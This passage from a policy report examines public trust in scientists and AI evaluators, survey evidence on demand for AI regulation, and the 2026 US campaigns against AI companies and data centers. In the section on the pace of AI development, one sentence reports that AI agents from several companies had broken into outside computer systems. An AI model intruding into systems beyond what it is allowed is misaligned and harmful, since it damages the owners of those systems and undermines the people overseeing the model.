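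People rated scientists highest on competence (4.02), followed by integrity (3.58), good intentions (3.55) and openness (3.33). While 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 42% thought they paid attention to what others think. AI evaluators who respond to public doubts by listing their credentials would be defending their competence, which people already tend to grant scientists.

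The survey has no earlier wave, so it can't show what the pandemic changed. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain, because tests showed that people in different countries did not use the answer scales in quite the same way. Online surveys also miss many people in poorer countries.

The best worldwide source on changes in trust over time is the charity Wellcome (2026), whose latest survey covered more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. Schröder, Dreyer and Nagels (2026), in *Vertrauen in Wissenschaft sinkt weltweit*, report that the share of people with at least some trust in science fell from 80% to 72%, while the share with little trust rose from 13% to 19%. Most of this decline seems to reverse a temporary rise, since *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind* (2026) describes trust as back at its pre-pandemic level. Trust fell most in parts of Latin America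 and Asia. In Germany, 93% had at least some trust.

Wellcome also found that trust rose in the United States, which seems to conflict with Pew's finding. The difference in their questions may explain part of this. Wellcome asked about trust in science, while Pew asked whether scientists act in the public's best interests, and someone who trusts scientific methods can still doubt scientists' motives.

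Wellcome found that trust in scientists fell fastest among people in financial insecurity, its most worrying result for AI oversight. If AI puts many people out of work, those with the strongest complaint against AI companies may also lose trust in the experts who oversee them. This is a guess, because the survey doesn't show whether losing an income makes a person trust scientists less.

### What people want scientists to do about policy

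Most people in the 68 countries want scientists to talk to the public and take some part in policy. Cologna and colleagues found that 83% thought scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate for specific policies, and 21% that they should be more involved in making policy. But about a quarter had no view, and people on the right were less keen.

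Americans are much more divided. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reported a Pew poll in which 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of policy. Support for an active part was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans.

The share of Germans who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56% in 2019 to 81% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, though the first question was about climate change and the second about the coronavirus. The share who said scientists should not get involved in politics also rose, from 29% in 2019 to 44% in November 2020. Many Germans apparently wanted politicians to use the evidence without scientists seeming to govern. In a July 2025 survey of 2,011 Germans by Wissenschaft im Dialog, people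 similarly wanted science to make debates more factual and correct false claims without clearly siding with a political party.

The UN's AI panel, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, fits this preference well. Evaluators have a harder time staying out of politics, because a finding that a model is too dangerous to release implies a policy even if they never recommend one.

People also disagree with what they think scientists' priorities are. Across the 68 countries, respondents most wanted research on public health, energy and poverty. They thought science gave all three too little attention and military technology too much. People who saw these mismatches tended to trust scientists less.

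### Distrusting scientists while citing research

Heyerdahl, Borzykh and colleagues (2023) found in *Outsciencing the scientists* that people can reject official scientists without rejecting scientific reasoning. In December 2020 they surveyed 1,000 people in each of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine. They used three questions about competence, honesty and the public interest to sort respondents into those who trusted their country's COVID-19 researchers and those who did not. They also let respondents explain in their own words where they thought the virus came from and whether they would accept a vaccine or treatment.

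In these explanations, people who distrusted scientists cited existing research 201 times, and people who trusted them cited it 200 times. Distrusters made 147 of the 261 requests for further research and 72 of the 118 complaints that results lacked transparency. One distruster rejected the theory that the virus came from animals because nobody had yet established a link, and called the viral sequence "surprising". The researchers describe this as an attempt to "outscience" the scientists. The counts come only from people who chose to write something and aren't adjusted for the size of the two groups, so they can't show which group is more likely to cite research.

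Distrusters also trusted some scientists. They praised Didier Raoult, a French researcher who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment, and one cited an unnamed Nobel laureate who said the virus was not natural. Such people are hard to dismiss as fake experts because they have real credentials. Many well-qualified scientists also disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, so a voter who dislikes METR's conclusion will easily find a computer scientist who dislikes it too.

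Many respondents thought scientists were powerless and served governments, economic interests or drug companies. Some who distrusted scientists claimed that drug companies had released the virus to sell vaccines. In these accounts, scientists play little part, and most of the blame falls on the people thought to control them. Here hostility to companies and distrust of scientists do go together, at least among people who believe in a conspiracy.

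Cotra's proposal that METR publish enough evidence for outsiders to reach their own conclusions would address the complaint about transparency and probably win over some skeptics who want to check the work. Others may be demanding a standard of proof that no study could meet, a possibility Heyerdahl and colleagues raise, and a longer report would only give those skeptics more to object to.

### Why Republicans lost confidence

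Kennedy and Kikuchi document the decline in Americans' trust in scientists but do not test its causes. The usual explanations are party leaders, school and business closures, changing advice, and scientists' ties to industry. Only the influence of political messages has experimental support here, and that support is indirect. The evidence for the other explanations consists of timing and correlations, much of it from Europe.

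Any explanation of the decline has to fit its timing. Republican confidence in scientists peaked in April 2020, after most American schools and many businesses had closed. It fell eight points by November and another 14 over the following 13 months, a period that included Joe Biden's first year as president, the vaccine campaign and fights over vaccine mandates. The explanation must also account for Democrats, who lived through the same pandemic but whose confidence barely changed.

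Some people may have changed parties rather than their view of scientists. If distrustful Democrats became Republicans and trusting Republicans left the party, the gap between the parties would grow without anyone losing confidence. Party switching could account for part of the gap, but not for the ten-point fall in confidence among all adults.

That gap is the first evidence for the influence of party cues, meaning signals from politicians and partisan media about whom to trust. Differences by education also support this explanation. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without a degree. Among Republicans the figures are 15% and 13%, so a college degree seems to make little difference to strong confidence. In Merkley's experiment, populist rhetoric strengthened the influence of existing distrust, which shows that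 political messages can affect how people respond to experts. But the experiment did not test messages from party leaders about the pandemic. Republicans may also have objected to restrictions on principle, without any prompting, and then blamed the scientists who recommended them. The national polls can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Closures alone are a weaker explanation, because confidence was still high after the first ones. Long school closures in the 2020–21 school year fit the timing better. In the German data, Bromme and colleagues used having children under 14 at home as a rough sign that closures had been a burden. These households had slightly lower trust in all three 2020 waves, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A good American test would compare Republicans in districts that reopened early with similar Republicans in districts that stayed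 closed.

Supporters of both parties heard official advice change, on masks for example, so the changes can't explain the partisan gap unless Republicans reacted to them differently than Democrats did. German evidence gives some reason to doubt that scientific disagreement does much harm to trust. About two-thirds of Germans said controversies between scientists are helpful, and those who thought so trusted science more. The share who thought scientists clearly separated what they knew from open questions fell from 54% to 47% during 2020, but holding this view had no clear link with trust once the researchers accounted for other attitudes. AI evaluators can take some comfort from this, since their conclusions will have to change as models do.

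Suspected conflicts of interest are the explanation most relevant to AI oversight. Germans asked for reasons to distrust scientists most often chose scientists' dependence on their funders. In 2019, 65% agreed with this reason, compared with 20% who agreed that scientists often make mistakes. Agreement with the funding reason fell to 52% in November 2020, even though drug companies were then at the center of the news. In the British experiment, a drug company's part in the vaccine effort also made people trust the industry more. These results show that suspicion about money is common, but not that it caused the American decline. Republicans' favorable view of private research makes it less likely to be the main cause.

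Party cues are the most likely of the four explanations for the size of the partisan gap, probably by shaping how people interpreted closures and reversals they had experienced themselves. If so, AI evaluators can't prevent a similar decline in trust just by being accurate. They also need politicians in both parties who have a reason to defend them.

### How losing one party can disable an overseer

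Average trust rose in Britain while opinions moved further apart, and it rose in Germany while trust among one party's supporters fell behind. An AI regulator that tracked only its overall rating would miss both kinds of change. Suppose that 70% of the supporters of each of two equally large parties trust the regulator. If trust then rises to 90% in one party and falls to 60% in the other, the average rises to 75%, but the regulator is probably in more danger than before.

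An American agency needs Congress to fund it and the president to let it use its powers. When a hostile party wins an election, high trust among the losing party's voters gives the agency little protection. Distrust matters less where the distrustful party is out of office, as Germany's AfD was at the federal level in 2020.

A party's leaders can also turn against experts before most of its voters do. In October 2025, 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and 76% considered government spending on research worthwhile. Kennedy and Kikuchi note that by then the Trump administration had already reduced the number of research grants and the federal science and health workforce, and had proposed drastic cuts to the science budget. Pearson writes that the administration uses the idea that science is untrustworthy to justify cutting budgets and taking political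 control of research. Congress resisted some of the budget cuts, so broad public support had some effect.

Cologna and colleagues warn that even a small distrustful minority can influence policy, especially if it gets a lot of media coverage and includes people in power. In the United States, about a third of one party's voters had little or no confidence in scientists. An AI regulator could lose its budget or its leadership even if most of the country, and most of the governing party's voters, still supported it.

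## How distrust of companies becomes demand for regulation

Many Americans in the October poll on data centers apparently wanted more regulation from a national government they did not trust. Millman adds that distrust of big technology companies runs across party lines. People can reasonably want rules from a government they distrust if they think unregulated companies are worse. Evidence from dozens of countries fits this explanation, but the AI surveys fit it less well. People who distrust AI companies are more likely to want AI slowed down and government in charge of the rules. They are no more likely to agree that AI needs regulation, perhaps because most people already agree.

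### Why people want rules from officials they distrust

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues, explains why distrust leads people to want regulation, using a mathematical model of a society in which some people are honest and others are not. Dishonest business owners harm everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods, and honest owners don't. The public votes on whether to let anyone open a business or have officials control who may.

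The officials come from the same population as the owners, so a society with a large share of dishonest owners has an equally large share of dishonest officials. An honest official can't tell honest owners from dishonest ones, so he turns everyone away. A dishonest official admits anyone who pays a bribe, and only dishonest owners pay.

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, suppose half the population is dishonest. Without regulation, everyone opens a business, and half of the businesses do harm. With regulation, a harmful business opens only when a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official, which happens a quarter of the time, and only half of those owners earn enough to afford the bribe. The share of people running harmful businesses therefore falls from a half to an eighth, even though half the officials are corrupt. The public also loses every honest business, but if the harm is large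 enough, it is still better off with regulation.

A simplified version, which is not in the paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. A person wants regulation when

u·h > k + v·b

u is the share of firms that are harmful, and h is the harm they would do without rules. k is the cost of having rules at all, v is the share of officials who are corrupt, and b is the damage corrupt officials do. The table uses the invented values h = 100, k = 20 and b = 40.

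| What the person believes | u | v | Harm without rules | Cost of rules | Wants regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most firms and officials are honest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 28 | No |
| Half of firms and half of officials are bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Half of firms are bad, but most officials are honest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 28 | Yes |
| Half of firms are bad, and most officials are worse | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 52 | No |

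In the first two rows, the person distrusts firms and officials equally, and more distrust leads to more demand for regulation. With these numbers, the person switches to favoring regulation when they think a third of each group is bad. This result depends on harmful firms doing more damage than corrupt officials. If b were as large as h, no amount of equal distrust would make regulation worthwhile.

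The last row matters most for AI oversight. Someone who thinks half of AI companies are dangerous stops supporting regulation only if they think more than three-quarters of the regulators are corrupt. This case can't occur in the published model, where officials are by assumption exactly as honest as everyone else. In real politics, a scandal can damage the regulators' reputation without changing the companies'.

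### Evidence from before AI

Aghion and colleagues tested the idea with the World Values Survey, a survey of people's values conducted in many countries since the 1980s. Across 57 countries, differences in how much people distrust one another account for about a third of the variation in the number of official steps needed to open a business. Distrust of major companies and distrust of civil servants are also each associated with more steps, after adjusting for income, education and population. The link between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries, partly because some former communist countries had high distrust and few rules.

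Individuals' answers are a better test of the model, because it is about what people want. On a ten-point scale, people with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.20 higher than others on wanting government to take more responsibility. For people with no confidence at all in civil servants, the difference was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Distrust of officials did not put people off government, though it might have been expected to.

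The effect of distrusting companies is small, though. Respondents were also asked whether people should do more to provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility, which sounds more like a question about welfare than about regulation.

A 2006 survey asked people in former communist countries whether a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market. Those who distrusted foreign companies were about eight percentage points more likely to prefer planning. Those who distrusted their government were also more likely to prefer it, by about three points, even though planning means letting the state run the economy.

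The researchers could also track how attitudes changed after communism ended. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households said corruption had grown since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose about 12 points more in formerly communist countries than in the mostly rich OECD countries. Support for government ownership of business also seems to have risen more, though this estimate is less certain. Many people lost jobs and income in the same decade, which could explain part of the change. Aghion and colleagues adjusted for unemployment, growth and inequality and found that these factors mattered less than the transition itself.

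"Regulation and Distrust" describes its evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof. In its model, regulation also sustains distrust, because controls let dishonest people collect bribes, which makes dishonesty profitable. The demand for control therefore persists too. If AI politics works the same way, a scandal at a regulator might lead to calls for harsher rules more often than calls to abolish the regulator.

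### What people in seven countries want from AI rules

The best international evidence on AI comes from a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design lets researchers measure how much each feature affects people's choices.

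Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about three points more likely if government wrote the rules instead of firms. The table gives both preferences by country, in percentage points. A negative number means people leaned toward firms, and an asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

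| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 |

Wanting safer AI is separate from wanting government in charge of it. Brazilians want safer AI but slightly prefer that companies write the rules. The Chinese have the strongest preference for government but hardly any preference for safety over innovation.

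Lundgren and Tallberg note that people generally trust technology companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. Neither country shows a clear preference for government rules, which fits the last row of the earlier table, where people doubt officials more than firms. Seven countries are too few to establish this link. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest a related explanation, that people turn to private rules where the state is less able to govern complex technology.

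The preference for government also depends on the subject. It was about five points for policing and three for warfare, but less than one for the workplace, where Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference. This gives some reason to doubt that fear of losing jobs to AI will become support for a government regulator.

Social position made a larger difference. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms about 8.5 points stronger. A populist can fairly claim that ordinary people want safety more than the elite does, but ordinary people also seem less attached to having government provide it. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

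### Whether distrust of AI companies raises support for regulation

People with high trust in technology companies still slightly preferred government rules, but less strongly than people with low trust in the companies. People with high trust in their government preferred government rules more strongly than people with low trust in it. Lundgren and Tallberg describe these differences without giving figures.

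People who saw AI as a risk to society, or its consequences as unpredictable, more strongly favored safety over innovation. The paper does not discuss whether trust also affected this preference. But people who distrust technology companies tend to see AI as riskier (the correlation between trust and perceived risk is −0.37), so they probably favor safety more as well.

Before the experiment, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3. If distrust of companies creates demand for regulation, people who trust technology firms should have scored lower. Lundgren and Tallberg write that trust in firms had no significant association with support. Their regression tables show something a little different:

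- In their main analysis, people with high trust in firms scored 0.13 points *higher* than people with low trust. The standard error is 0.08, which gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the result is not significant by the usual 0.05 standard.
- In a second analysis, they looked at whether people agreed at all, meaning a score of 5 or more. People with high trust in firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, with a p-value of about 0.02. This result is significant.

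The article's statement is therefore right only about the main analysis. The table's note defines one asterisk as a p-value below 0.05, but the main result has one asterisk and a p-value of about 0.10. The asterisks would make sense if one, two and three of them marked p-value thresholds of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

Both estimates have the opposite sign from what the theory predicts. This may be because the analyses compare people who see AI as equally risky. If distrust of companies makes people see AI as dangerous, and seeing it as dangerous makes them want regulation, this comparison removes the effect the theory describes. But without adjusting for perceived risk, the correlation between trust in firms and support for regulation is 0.04, so there is little sign of a hidden effect in the combined sample.

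A better explanation may be that agreeing that "AI requires regulation" commits people to very little. Someone who trusts the companies can agree while imagining light rules that the companies help to write, and someone who distrusts them can agree while imagining a ban.

In an American survey, people who trusted AI companies less tended to support stricter measures more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed this mid-2023 survey of 1,099 adults, which covered slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI, including systems smarter than humans. Among people with similar trust in government and in AI technology, each standard deviation of extra trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down and 0.11 less for bans.

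When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI down shrank to −0.14, and the link with support for bans disappeared. Perceived danger was by far the strongest predictor of support for both policies. Distrust of companies may lead people to support bans mainly by convincing them that AI is dangerous, though a single survey can't show which opinion came first.

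People who trusted government more tended to be less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), because people who trust government usually trust AI companies too (a correlation of 0.68), and those who trust the companies see less need to restrain them. But among people with equal trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted government more were slightly more supportive of slowing AI down and of bans.

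Both results fit the inequality. The people who most want to restrict AI tend to distrust both companies and government, as in its second row. But if someone's opinion of the companies stays the same, a better opinion of government makes regulation more attractive. The link with trust in government was stronger when Bullock and colleagues combined the trust question with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Doubts about government's ability to regulate AI may therefore matter as well as doubts about its honesty.

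AI safety advocates will therefore probably win some support for strong measures by attacking the companies, but will probably lose some of it if they also attack the government.

### Whom Americans trust to test or govern AI

American demand for AI regulation is still growing. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Support was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans, a much smaller gap than in confidence in scientists. At about the same time, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

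When polls include independent experts as an option, they usually rank at or near the top, as they did in Navigator Research's poll. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, with similar support across party lines. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked who should decide on the development of the most advanced systems. The top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by technology companies.

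Polls differ on whether people trust government or companies more with AI. In Fathom's survey, 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reported the opposite order. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe, 30% of respondents chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic.

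The difference in wording may explain much of this. When asked who could govern AI effectively, people may think of who understands it, which favors the companies, but they have an obvious reason not to choose a company to judge its own product. Gallup found in 2026 that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, so opinion may also have shifted between the two polls.

The other 56% in the Verasight poll said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet 89% supported independent review of AI systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block risky ones. Many people therefore want somebody to check AI models but haven't decided whom they would believe.

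Other polls show similar support for checks in principle. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found majority support for both government regulation and independent expert testing.

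Like the Navigator question, these polls measure demand for an ideal overseer. They are useful to politicians deciding whether to create an overseer, but are a much weaker guide to whether people will accept a real one's findings, especially once somebody accuses it of capture.

### Bans, fixed rules and expert judgment

Distrust may create demand for regulation that leaves little room for expert judgment. In Aghion and colleagues' model, honest officials turn every business away because they can't tell which ones are harmful. AI evaluators are supposed to make that distinction. The model can explain why distrustful people want AI companies restrained, but it can't show that they would accept an expert's conclusion that a particular AI system is safe enough to release.

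Extending the inequality shows why they might not. Suppose that expert judgment has the same costs as before, k = 20 and b = 40. A flat ban has a higher direct cost because it also blocks harmless products, so let k = 30. But it gives officials fewer decisions to corrupt, so let b = 10. Assume that both prevent the same amount of harm.

In an invented example, someone who thinks 20% of officials are corrupt expects a loss of 28 from expert judgment and 32 from a ban, and so prefers expert judgment. Someone who thinks half are corrupt expects losses of 40 and 35, and so prefers the ban. The preference changes when a person thinks a third of officials are corrupt.

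A ban is also easier for ordinary people to check. Neighbors can see whether a company has built a data center, but they can't see whether METR judged a model's abilities correctly. A person who expects experts to give in to pressure has a good reason to prefer a rule that anyone can check.

Many bans would still need experts. One proposal in the survey that Bullock and colleagues used was a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Experts would have to set the size limit and revise it as training methods improve. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe, and experts would have to judge whether it had been. A ban of this kind would change the experts' job and perhaps give them more power, since companies could not proceed without their approval.

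Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Bullock and colleagues asked people to choose between a fixed rule and expert judgment. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would write the rules, but not how much discretion the rules would leave. Bullock and colleagues had people rate slowing AI down and banning it separately, so a respondent could support both. The poll questions about independent review and federal powers to block AI also don't ask people to choose between those measures and a ban.

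Bullock and colleagues' results allow an indirect check. If distrust of government pushed people from milder measures toward bans, trust in government should raise support for slowing AI down noticeably more than it raises support for bans. The two links were nearly the same, at 0.23 for slowing down and 0.20 for bans with the combined measure of trust, and 0.09 for both with the single question. But the check is weak, because slowing AI down isn't the same as letting experts decide case by case.

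A conjoint experiment could test the idea by asking people to choose between proposals. Some proposals would ban any model above a fixed size, and others would let experts approve or reject each model. Depending on the proposal, the experts would work for the government, a university or an organization with staff inside the company. If distrust leads people to prefer fixed rules, those with little trust in officials should choose the ban more often than others do, especially when the experts work for the government. If they choose expert approval as often as everyone else when the experts come from a university, they object to particular overseers, and a more independent evaluator could still gain their support.

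## What anti-big-tech campaigns have won and what they ask for

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Americans angry at AI companies helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws, turned local votes against data centers, and campaigned against industry-backed candidates, most of whom lost. Nearly all of these victories blocked something companies wanted. Few gave any expert the money or authority to check an AI model, and many of the campaigners' demands would not need experts at all.

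### The vote that saved state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht credits the removal to popular opposition, which Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn voiced in Washington. Leicht thinks this worked because senators believed the anger was genuine. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, also took part but mattered much less than Bannon.

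The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. The vote created no regulator, but it left state legislators free to act, and California and New York later passed laws requiring AI developers to submit safety plans.

Encode, a youth group that campaigned for both laws, doesn't consider the plans themselves very important, since many companies were already writing them voluntarily. A speaker from the group told Qureshi on a podcast that the main achievement was building the states' capacity to regulate. Bannon's followers had probably never thought about safety plans, but they helped defeat the moratorium, which left room for laws that AI safety advocates wanted.

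### How fast people want AI to move

By September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into outside computer systems, Amodei had called for slower development, and Trump had rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year, by Fox News, CBS News, Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and The Economist. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer.

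| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| CBS News, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77 | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
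| The Economist, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

CBS News and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart and offered similar choices, from stopping development to speeding it up. Quinnipiac added the condition about evaluating safety, and its total was 22 points higher. The polls differed in other ways, so the condition may not explain the whole gap. Still, some people seem more willing to support a slowdown that has a purpose and an end.

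Of the four polls that reported results by party, the CBS poll was also the only one in which most Republicans did not choose the cautious answer. Its question was about what companies should do, while the questions in the other three were only about whether AI was moving too fast. Many Republicans are apparently uneasy about how fast AI is moving but don't want companies to slow down.

### The local votes on data centers

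Voters acted most clearly on data centers. On 3 November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centers and other developments. The measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics.

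These results are stronger evidence of public feeling than the races for Congress, because a ballot measure has no party label. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted. The places weren't a random sample, though, because a town is more likely to hold a vote on data centers if many residents already object to one. A Gallup survey from May, cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), is a better guide to national opinion. It found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their own community.

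Opposition to data centers is also a weak measure of views about AI oversight. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and those complaints would apply equally to a data center that ran perfectly safe models. But some people in focus groups worried about surveillance, and Persily thought broader fears about AI affected how people saw the data centers.

### The money in the congressional elections

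Most AI political spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry group, wants one federal AI law in place of state laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, on the AI safety side, wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. The populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mostly spend money opposing candidates.

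Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by industry super PACs and $44.4 million by safety and populist ones. This lead is surprising because Guardrails Alliance had about $5 million when it launched in June, while Leading the Future had $100 million or more (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). But much of the safety side's money also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

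The table gives each group's record in the general election, based on the races Gage lists.

| Group | Side | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry | Lost three competitive races; its wins were mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | AI safety | Four Democrats it supported won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Populist | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Populist | All five candidates it opposed lost |

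Gage scores the populists at "11 for 11", but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so there were only ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Democrats gained seats almost everywhere in 2026, taking more than 40 House seats from Republicans. A group that had opposed Republicans chosen at random in close races would also have done very well, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

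Public First supported candidates of both parties who favored AI safety rules. The Democrats won, and most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. These results suggest that a candidate's party mattered much more in these races than which side of the AI debate paid for the ads.

Guardrails Alliance also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future supported. Gomez lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. A national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat, but a challenge from the left can succeed for many reasons, and a single race isn't enough to show that AI money was the deciding one.

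Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were AI "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek also found that party predicted members' support for data centers, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will remove many of the industry's supporters.

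*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to the role of data centers in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. But surprise wins are also common in wave years. To tell how much data centers contributed, researchers would need to compare districts where they were an issue with otherwise similar districts where they weren't.

Heavy spending had already failed to help either side in a race without any wave. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future pledged at least $10 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI law. According to Bores (2026), the group's founders said they wanted to "make an example" of him. Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* puts the spending in Bores's favor at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom Leicht describes as the presumptive nominee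 from the start. The attacks on Bores had mainly made him better known.

### How AI could be a major factor for 56% and the main one for 1%

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

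Both figures can be right. The exit poll let voters rate AI separately from other issues, so one person could call five issues major. Buchanan's figure seems to come from a question that asked people to pick their main reason from a list. If 56 of 100 voters consider data centers a major factor, but 55 of those 56 care more about prices or President Trump, only 1% will name AI when allowed one answer.

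The two questions may also have covered different subjects. Somebody who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill could tell the exit pollster that data centers mattered and tell Cygnal that the cost of living mattered. Campaigns encouraged people to connect data centers with living costs. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated Republican senator Darline Graham with ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data center than about living costs.

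Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases its headline on the exit poll, but the headline goes too far, because a lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centers a major factor in a vote that was never in doubt. Politicians would still be unwise to ignore the issue because of the 1% figure. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters like these would support action against AI companies but have no particular action in mind, so organized groups get to decide what to propose.

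### What the campaigners ask for

Some of these demands would create or fund expert oversight, some would restrain companies in ways that need no expert judgment about AI models, and some concern a different problem. The table also includes the Great American AI Act, a proposal from outside the populist camp, because the fight over it is relevant later in this report.

| Demand | Supporters | Expert oversight |
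|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Creates it |
| Federal agency to evaluate AI before deployment | Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group | Creates it |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Funds it |
| Data center bans | Local voters and some state politicians | Bypasses it |
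| Liability for harm | Left-wing journalists and Penniman | Bypasses it |
| Making AI money toxic in politics | Guardrails Alliance | Ignores it |
| Tracking jobs lost to AI | Hawley and Senator Mark Warner (Democrat) | Ignores it |

Some demands are too vague to classify. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that, in October, the campaign group Guardrails Action threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A candidate could promise either a new evaluation agency or an outright ban and plausibly claim to have complied.

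**Technical evaluation.** Hawley's AI Risk Evaluation Act is good evidence that anti-corporate politics can lead to a demand for experts, because he is one of the Republican Party's best-known critics of big technology companies. The bill would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over information or they could not release a system, whereas METR can't stop a release. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

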